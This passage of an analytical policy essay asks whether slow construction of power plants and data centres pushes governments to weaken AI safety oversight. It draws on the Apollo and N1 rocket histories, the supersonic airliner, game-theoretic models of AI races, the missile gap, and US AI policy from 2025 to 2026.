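NASA did skip some tests to save time, and this caused no disaster. Engineers had traditionally flown a new rocket one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran the human spaceflight programme, decided that the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages working. *Apollo 4*, an account of that launch, describes this "all-up" testing as both a calculated risk and the quickest way to a landing. The second Saturn V, in April 1968, shook violently and lost two second-stage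 engines. NASA had planned a third flight without a crew, but its engineers traced the faults and tested the repairs on the ground. In December it used the third Saturn V to send three astronauts around the Moon, partly because the Soviets seemed close to doing the same.

The race therefore made NASA faster in these cases. But NASA could safely drop test flights only because it had spent years on ground tests, which the Soviets had skipped. Without those tests, a Moon rocket could fly sooner, but each failed flight delayed its builders by months or years.

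### Money, divided leadership and a late start

The Soviet Union might have lost the race even with perfect tests, most obviously because it started late. An early Saturn rocket flew in October 1961, while Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet spacecraft designer, was still trying to win a firm commitment to a Moon programme. Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* dates the Soviet decision to August 1964. Kamanin also blamed delay, writing in 1968 that the N1 and its lunar craft had taken three years too long to build.

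Starting three years late easily explains why the Soviet Union didn't land a cosmonaut on the Moon first, but not why its N1 rocket never worked. The United States took six and a half years from Kennedy's speech to the first successful Saturn V. At the same pace, the Soviet Union, which decided on a landing in August 1964, would have had a working rocket by early 1971. The N1 failed twice after that, even though design work on it had begun well before the decision to land.

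The Soviet lunar project also had less money than Apollo. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, cites a Soviet newspaper's figure of 4.5 billion roubles for the project. At the official exchange rate of the 1960s that was $5 billion, about a fifth of Apollo's cost. Official rates were a poor guide to what a rouble could buy, so the real difference may have been smaller. The shortage of money was also one reason the Soviets had no test stand, so part of its effect came through the lack of testing.

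Divided leadership badly damaged the Soviet lunar effort. Korolev fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's best designer of rocket engines, over which fuels to use, and had to build the N1 without him. He turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a designer of aircraft engines, whose engines were smaller, so the rocket needed thirty of them. Korolev died in 1966. The government meanwhile ran two lunar programmes with different rockets and spacecraft, one to land on the Moon and one only to fly around it, which it hoped to do by the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution in November 1967. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, Korolev had also accepted a heavy guidance system from an old ally, although his own staff warned that it could delay the flight around the Moon by two or three years.

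All of these explanations are partly right, so the lack of testing was one serious cause among several. They also count against the idea that autocracies always build faster. The Soviet government could order thousands of engineers to work on a project, but it could not make its chief designers cooperate. It also kept the N1 secret, so it did not have to explain its failures to the public, and most Soviet citizens first read about the rocket in 1989.

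### The airliner that Congress cancelled

In June 1963 Kennedy proposed that the government help pay for an American supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. Supporters warned that without one, America would lose its lead in aviation, along with exports and jobs. Boeing won the contract with a design larger and faster than Concorde.

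The problem was noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. In 1964 the government tested whether the public would tolerate these booms by producing about eight a day over Oklahoma City for six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with them. Critics also doubted that the aircraft would pay for itself.

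The Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. President Nixon campaigned hard for the American airliner, partly by pointing to this foreign competition. Congress still decided that the airliner wasn't worth the cost, and in March 1971 both chambers voted against further funding, the Senate by 51 to 46.

The immediate losses included thousands of jobs at Boeing and hundreds of millions of dollars that the government wrote off. But America's rivals gained little by continuing to build supersonic airliners. Siddiqi lists the Tu-144 among the Soviet projects meant to combine usefulness with spectacle. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and the model carried passengers for only about seven months. Airlines put just 14 Concordes into service, and Britain and France never recovered their development costs. Boeing, meanwhile, sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s. America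 missed out on the prestige and some engineering experience, but it kept its lead in airliners.

The comparison is not quite fair to Concorde. According to Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973, citing public opinion surveys about noise. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed but not the United States, which made it less attractive to airlines. Expensive fuel also hurt it. Without the ban, a supersonic airliner might have done better, but its noise would have disturbed the sleep of people under its route.

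On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days (*Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, Federal Register, 2025). In a fact sheet, the White House (2025) argued that America had led the field until "decades of stifling regulations grounded progress". But Congress had stopped the American airliner two years before the ban. The ban may still have discouraged later designs.

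The FAA published its first proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months after the deadline, and hopes to finish two new rules by mid-2027. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* says the rules would replace the ban with noise limits, allowing supersonic flight over land if no harmful boom reached the ground. NASA is testing the X-59, an aircraft designed to turn the boom into a quieter thump. The House has also passed a bill to end the ban, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026).

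No country has had a supersonic airliner in service since Concorde retired in 2003, though Trump's order repeatedly uses the language of a race. Better technology is a stronger reason than competition to change the rule. If the new limits work, people on the ground will keep most of the protection they have had since 1973.

### How AI development differs

The Moon race had a clear finish line. NASA could judge whether a pause endangered the goal, and after the landing in July 1969 neither side had much reason to keep hurrying. AI developers have no agreed finish line, so each new model can give them a reason to rush the next one. A government that left the AI race would be less sure of what it was giving up than Congress was when it stopped funding the supersonic airliner in 1971, particularly if a lead in AI turned out to bring military power.

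Apollo was also a government programme. Private companies built the hardware, but NASA decided when to fly, and no other American agency could go to the Moon in its place while it redesigned the capsule. By contrast, an AI company that pauses on its own may lose customers to a competitor within weeks.

The people who died in the Apollo and Soyuz accidents were trained crew who had volunteered for dangerous work. Few outsiders were at risk, although the Tu-144 that crashed near Paris killed eight people on the ground. A failure in a widely used AI model could harm many people who never agreed to take part in a test. It could also be much harder to notice than a rocket exploding on its launch pad, and a developer won't stop to repair a failure it hasn't noticed.

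## How slow construction could put pressure on AI rules

Premise 5 is that governments loosen AI oversight because their countries build slowly. Construction delays can only have this effect by influencing someone's decision to weaken oversight, such as the testing of AI models. They could do so in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence. Developers short of compute may want to release models faster to compensate. Politicians may attach AI deregulation to a popular bill about construction. Companies may threaten to build abroad. Or slow building may add to a general fear of falling behind.

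### Making up for lost compute

A developer whose data centre opens late has less compute than it planned. It can use a smaller share of that compute for safety, or release models with less testing to earn money sooner, and it may ask the government to drop rules that stand in the way. Of the four routes, only this one depends on premise 4, because it makes sense only if looser rules save a useful amount of time.

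*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can be used to estimate how much time a developer could recover by moving compute from safety to research. In the model, AI companies divide their compute between customers, research and safety, and quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace. A company at full speed uses half of its compute for research and 5 per cent for safety, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With half as much compute for research, it takes 22.1 months. If a company that had lost half its compute moved all its remaining safety compute into research, it would need about 21.5 months by the same formula, recovering 18 days of a four-month delay. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a company that used more of its compute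 for safety could recover more.

A shortage of compute could even make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. When compute gets more expensive, they build weaker systems, which are easier to make safe, but they also use less compute for safety. The net effect depends on how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and a shortage halves both amounts. If safety is also inversely proportional to the square of performance, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 per cent. If it is instead inversely proportional to the square root of performance, the odds fall by 16 per cent.

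That result applies to a shortage that affects every competitor equally. When only one competitor gets cheaper compute, safety often falls at first, then recovers once that competitor is too far ahead for the others to keep up.

If lost compute were causing the pressure on AI rules, the developers with the worst power shortages would ask for relief most urgently. They would object to rules that use up compute or delay a release, and care much less about rules on copyright or discrimination. They would also lose interest in relief once their sites had power.

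### Attaching AI clauses to construction bills

New power lines create jobs and can lower electricity bills, so politicians of both parties can support them. Freeing AI companies from safety rules is more divisive. A politician who wants both can put them in the same legislation, so that colleagues who want the power lines have to accept the AI clause too. Those colleagues may concede more on AI rules if the power shortage is worse.

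The clearest sign of this pressure would be a clause about AI models in a law on permits or electricity, passed with votes from legislators who had opposed the same clause on its own. The evidence would be stronger if some of them said they had accepted the clause to get the rest of the law passed. If the clause also appears in bills on other subjects, its sponsors are probably just looking for any bill likely to pass. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, though as Abiri notes, it never became law. The permitting law of December 2026 would have been an ideal bill for such a clause, but Congress left AI oversight out of it.

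A government can also use a package to strengthen oversight. Biden did this in January 2025, when he offered federal land to developers who agreed to security evaluations of their models.

### Threatening to build abroad

Slow construction makes a company's threat to leave more believable, because the company already has a reason to go. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a data centre opens 20 months sooner in the United Arab Emirates than in Germany. If a company tells a German minister that an AI rule will drive its project to the Gulf, the minister cannot easily tell whether it is really objecting to the rule or to grid delays.

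Yet moving a data centre does little to help a company escape AI oversight. The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company offers in the EU, wherever it trains them. To avoid the law, the company has to give up its European customers, which costs far more than building elsewhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned act, a threat that Abiri cites. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. If a country required a licence to train models on its territory, companies could escape that rule more easily by building abroad, so their threats to leave would be more convincing.

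If threats to build abroad work, we would expect governments to drop the particular rules that companies complain about, and the companies to then build at home. One could test whether the rules matter to companies by comparing places that have strict AI rules and quick grid connections with places that have light rules and slow connections. If companies keep choosing the places with strict rules and quick connections, they care mostly about power, and a government could keep its rules and expect them to build anyway.

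### Fear of falling behind

Officials may come to oppose AI rules out of a general fear of falling behind, without having a particular data centre, bill or threat in mind. They see that China builds more power stations, add this to other bad news, and conclude that their country should avoid rules that might slow it down. They may never work out how much delay a rule would cause.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* traces some of this fear to people who stand to gain from it. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing towards superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which reminds them of earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat.

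A race does not have to lead to weaker safety standards. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), established methods for deciding how much risk a dangerous system may pose date back to the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. The paper objects that people now cite a supposed arms race with China as a reason to abandon those methods.

A fear of falling behind a rival would be hard to connect to slow construction if any bad news about the rival could set it off. Governments would then loosen rules after events such as the release of a strong Chinese model, even in countries with plenty of electricity. New power stations would not end the pressure, because people would find other signs that they were behind.

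### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how a close rival can lead a developer to take risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. With probability s, the AI works as intended. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

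A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer. To get ahead, the runner-up must set its safety just below s − D, where s is the leader's safety level. It compares two payoffs:

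- If it overtakes, it wins, and its AI succeeds with probability of about s − D, so its expected payoff is s − D.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so its expected payoff is s × (1 − e).

Overtaking pays when s − D is greater than s − se, which means when se is greater than D. The highest safety level at which the leader can be sure of staying in front is therefore

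s = D/e,

or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the rival builds data centres faster and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. The leader values safety as much as before, but its smaller lead leaves less room for it. This is the best theoretical case for premise 5, but it requires faster building to shrink the lead in AI, which a shortage of chips has so far prevented in China's case.

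Lower enmity has the same effect as a larger lead. If enmity fell to 0.1, even the lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety.

### When safety is cheap

Complete safety is very expensive in this model. It costs one full point of score, more than three times the larger lead in the example. The model becomes more useful here with one addition that Armstrong and colleagues did not make, a separate cost k for each unit of safety. A team's score is then c − ks, and the runner-up has to reduce its safety by D/k to overtake. The same comparison of payoffs gives

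s = D/(ke),

again with a maximum of 1. If oversight is cheap, with k = 0.01, the lead of 0.1 gives

0.1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 20,

far above the maximum, so the leader can afford complete safety. Its lead would have to shrink below 0.005 before it had any reason to take fewer precautions.

Only the ratio of D to k matters, so both can be measured in months. If the leader is three months ahead, the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate for the United States, and enmity is 0.5, the leader can be completely safe as long as this delays it by less than 3 ÷ 0.5 = six months. Scott Alexander estimates that current American rules cause a delay of less than a week.

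But complete safety in the model means no chance of disaster, and nobody can buy that with today's tests. If it took two years of extra research, the same three-month lead would allow a safety level of only

3 ÷ (24 × 0.5) = 0.25.

A country with a small lead therefore has little reason to drop tests that cause little delay, but it may be unwilling to accept the much slower development that real safety could require.

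Armstrong and colleagues note that, unlike in their model, teams may be unsure of one another's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and respond to each other over time. The model also has no government that could impose the same rule on every team, and no way for the teams to make a deal. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, although some safety research has made AI more useful. Teams get their capability by chance and don't build anything, so slow construction can appear only as a smaller lead.

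More information can make disaster more likely in a race between two AI teams. Suppose the teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 67 per cent, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Satellites can photograph power stations and data centres, so countries that compete in building them know a lot about each other's progress.

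### Who cuts safety, the leader or the laggard?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety because the laggard might otherwise overtake it. In several later models, the laggard takes the greater risks.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) describes two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. The laggard waits if it is only moderately hostile or too weak to have much chance of winning. If it is very hostile and still has a chance, it deploys early, and the leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If this very hostile laggard catches up, the danger falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

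*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, assuming a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

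These two models disagree about close races because their assumptions about knowledge differ. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that catches up has also learned to use the technology more safely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, catching up improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't make its AI safer. AI probably fits each model in part. A developer that trails in computing power may know as much about safety as the leader, since researchers publish much of that work.

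The leader can also be the more careful one when companies compete. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader eventually pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up, while the follower keeps racing.

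Fudenberg and Koh also find that hiding new AI models from a rival makes restraint harder, because firms that see a rival speed up can respond, and this discourages cheating. Information increases the danger in the older model of the race, where teams choose their safety only once and so can only react to knowing that a rival is close. AI development is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, so governments that weaken disclosure rules may make the race harder to slow down.

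What if nobody has a lead? The competitors in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, start level. Those who skip precautions work v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. Teams copy whichever behaviour pays best. When the final prize is large and close, everyone is better off if all are careful, provided that

p > 1 − 1/v,

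but careful behaviour spreads on its own only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. In the range between them, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, all the teams would gain from a rule that made everyone take precautions. Below 33 per cent, such a rule would do more harm than good.

Suppose instead that a team gains only 1 per cent in speed by skipping precautions. The thresholds become 1 and 67 per cent. The dilemma zone is now larger, because even a tiny advantage decides a race between equals. The formula s = D/(ke) has the same implication: with no lead, the leader's safety is zero, however little safety slows development. Oversight that causes little delay is therefore secure in a country with a clear lead, but competitors who are level may still cut it unless a common rule binds them.

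Gan estimates that three competing companies would take 18 months to go from automated engineering to superhuman science, or 69 months under a rule that limits research by all three. With the pessimistic assumptions of the main scenario, the rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls much less. A government can impose such a rule on companies in its own country, but no government can impose one on both the United States and China.

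Experiments on how people behave in such races are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers expected players to be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, but found no significant difference.

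Among the 338 players in this part of the analysis, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind and less when they were ahead. The evidence for this second pattern was weaker, because the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis took account of each player's first move. The results also may not apply to governments, which have advisers, voters and more time to think than individuals in a game.

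The United States leads China in compute but trails it in power supply. In most of these models, a country with a clear lead in AI can be careful, while its rival has more reason to take risks. If American officials judge the race by power supply, they may believe they are behind and take more risks, even though the United States is ahead.

### The missile gap

Something similar happened between 1957 and 1961. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. A month later a committee of experts secretly warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could soon have enough of these missiles to threaten American bombers on the ground. Intelligence agencies predicted it would have hundreds within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories turned out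 missiles like sausages.

Senator John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because American spy planes had found few signs of missile bases, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally gave the highest estimates of Soviet numbers. In September 1961, with the help of the first spy satellites, American intelligence reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had several times as many.

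The false belief in a missile gap still changed policy. Eisenhower's government sped up its missile programmes and agreed with Britain, Italy and Turkey to place medium-range missiles in those countries. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for money to build more missiles and submarines, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters the month before that there was no gap. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then many people had a stake in the build-up, and it continued despite better information.

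This case supports the idea that fear of falling behind can change policy even when the country is ahead. It gives less support to premise 5, because the government responded mainly by building more. Eisenhower did loosen one important safeguard in those years. Stafford and colleagues recount that he gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, knowing that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. But he did this to prevent a communications breakdown from delaying them, and the missile gap does not seem to have been his reason.

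Unlike the missile gap, Lehane's "electron gap" is real, since China adds far more generating capacity than the United States. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the United States is behind in AI. In the first example above, a leader with a true lead of 0.3 who believed it was only 0.1 would needlessly reduce its safety from 0.6 to 0.2. Such a mistake should be easier to correct today than in Eisenhower's time, because his best evidence was secret, while anyone can now look up estimates of how much compute each country has.

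## AI oversight in the United States, 2025 and 2026

The federal government loosened AI oversight in 2025 and began to tighten it in 2026, although almost all of the new measures are voluntary for developers. American power shortages did not ease between those two years, so slow construction (premise 5) cannot by itself explain why policy changed direction. President Trump and his advisers often mentioned China, but not slow construction, when explaining why they loosened oversight.

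### Loosening in 2025

President Biden had set the main federal rules on AI models in October 2023. In his executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. Nobody needed official approval to train a model or build a cluster.

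Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend or rescind whatever hindered American "global AI dominance". His stated reasons were to keep the country's lead and to free AI systems from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not mention data centres or electricity.

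In July 2025, Trump's advisers recommended in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* that federal agencies repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI and consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funding. They also wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to revisit old cases that might burden AI companies. But they added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, and they proposed both more research on testing models and federal evaluations of the most capable ones for national security risks. CSET points out that these were all proposals and covered only what federal agencies could do.

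The House's budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In the Senate, Ted Cruz led the effort to keep the ban, arguing that state rules would hold back market growth (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Under his version, states could receive a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure only if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. More than 260 state legislators objected to the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

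House Republican leaders tried again in November to pass the ban, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill. Trump supported them in a post online, warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race" and complaining about "Woke AI". Congress left the ban out of that bill too. The ban's sponsors had now tried to attach it to two bills on unrelated subjects, which suggests that they had no special interest in construction.

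About three weeks after his post, Trump tried to achieve part of this by himself with an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list would lose some of their federal broadband money.

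An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Trump's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers. That complaint has little to do with how fast American companies can train models.

### The order Trump cancelled

By the spring of 2026, banks and other institutions were worried about how good AI had become at finding security flaws in software, according to WDBO. The White House prepared an order under which developers could let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days before release. It invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about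 three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

Trump gave his reasons at an event on refrigerant rules, transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces New EPA Rules on Refrigerants* (2026). He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everyone else in AI, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He also said AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs", and he thought the order "could have been a blocker".

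When a reporter asked about AI, he said he feared losing a lead, but he did not mention power stations, data centres or fabs. Nor did he blame regulation for holding back the chip industry, though earlier at the same event he had complained that a Biden-era rule on refrigerants made semiconductors harder to manufacture and so endangered national security.

The people who changed his mind don't seem to have made the connection either. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks was concerned the voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow down American developers and give China the lead. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (people who expect AI to end in catastrophe).

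Sacks had a point about speed. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a developer taking part in a 90-day review would release its model later than one that refused. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, government testers would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, but about two if each took 30.

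His concern about licensing was weaker, because the leaked draft expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. A voluntary programme can become compulsory, but only if Congress or a future president decides to make it so.

Trump signed an order on 2 June. Its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The main change was to cut the 90-day period to 30 days, as *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains. This suggests that somebody was worried about delay. But the worry was that testing would slow a country already in the lead, whereas premise 5 requires a country to drop tests because it has fallen behind in building.

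### Tightening in 2026

The signed order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has the National Security Agency decide, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because those partners also get the model before its public release.

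The June order sets deadlines for agencies but imposes no duties on developers. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already promised to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Outsiders could not easily judge what the order added, because the government kept the details of the programme secret. In its September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, urged Trump to publish the details.

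Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. The bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. These developers would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and what they do if a model evades oversight inside the company.

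Breaking the rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That would be nearly three-quarters of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but the largest developers could afford it.

In exchange, the bill would override, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, but not state laws on using them. Trahan's office says the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers, which state attorneys general could still enforce. California would lose its rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the pre-emption a "generational mistake" because states could not respond to new dangers while it lasted. The bill would therefore loosen some oversight and tighten the rest. Trahan defended the bill by citing growing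 threats to security, safety and jobs.

In September, three senators were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in court. This draft would also override state laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and had not published a text.

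Cruz, one of the three, had led the campaign to stop states from regulating AI. He may be accepting federal oversight in exchange for pre-emption, which he has wanted since 2025. Even so, he was discussing a power to block models, which is much stronger than anything in Biden's order.

Neither draft has become law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the September recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. The White House proposed overriding state laws without creating a new regulator, according to the entry *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials also drafted an order to create an organisation through which leading developers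 would regulate themselves, but the order stalled.

That month the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a coordinated slowdown. Trump rejected it (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), and he and his allies called the companies' fears exaggerated or self-serving. He again said he did not want to give up America's edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

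Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start work before they know what to check.

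| Measure | Effect on AI oversight | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | ended the duty to report safety tests | federal agencies |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | proposed fewer rules but more testing | nobody |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | would have stopped states from regulating AI | nobody, because it failed |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | threatens states with lawsuits and loss of funds | federal agencies |
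| Vetting order, June 2026 | lets the government test models early | federal agencies; developers can decline |
| House draft, June 2026 | safety frameworks, audits, fines and pre-emption | nobody unless Congress passes it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | duty of care, power to block models and pre-emption | nobody unless Congress passes it |
| Accord of September 2026, with December deadlines | safety teams and outside auditors | nobody by law; companies made promises |

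No federal measure in the table requires a developer to test a model. The main binding American rules on the most capable models are state laws such as California's SB 53, which Trump and Cruz have tried to override.

### Where construction and AI rules meet

Trump and his advisers set out their reasons in the orders of January 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, the Action Plan, Trump's November post and his answer to reporters in May. They do not give slow construction as a reason to loosen AI oversight in any of these six texts. Only the Action Plan and the December order deal with both construction and AI oversight.

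The Action Plan comes closer to premise 1 than any other official document. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated while "China has rapidly built out their grid", and that "America's path to AI dominance depends on changing this troubling trend." It could easily have argued here that slow building makes AI rules too great a burden, but it instead recommends building faster, through quicker permits, federal land for data centres and a better grid.

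In the December order, Trump told the Commerce Department to describe how differing state AI laws threaten federally funded broadband projects. He explicitly links AI rules to construction, but he presents the rules as a threat to construction, which reverses the argument that slow construction leads democracies to weaken oversight. Broadband also has little to do with the power stations, data centres and fabs that developers need to train models.

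Politicians have also linked construction to AI oversight in other ways. Cruz offered states $500 million to build in return for dropping AI rules. Biden sought more oversight, offering federal land in return for security evaluations. The permitting law of December 2026 included neither kind of exchange.

Officials do not always write down their reasons, and one who privately worried about the grid might cite China instead. But this administration had no reason to hide that worry, since it complained openly about slow construction when it wanted faster permits.

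### Other explanations

A general dislike of regulation explains much of the loosening. Trump cancelled the vetting order just after announcing the repeal of rules on refrigerants, and he boasted that his government was removing 43 or 44 regulations for each one it added. Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks any federal regulation of AI will harm innovation and that he also sees a potentially existential race with China. Someone with those beliefs would oppose AI rules even if the United States had plenty of electricity. The same dislike explains the variety of reasons in the orders, from ideological bias to the burden of fifty sets of state laws.

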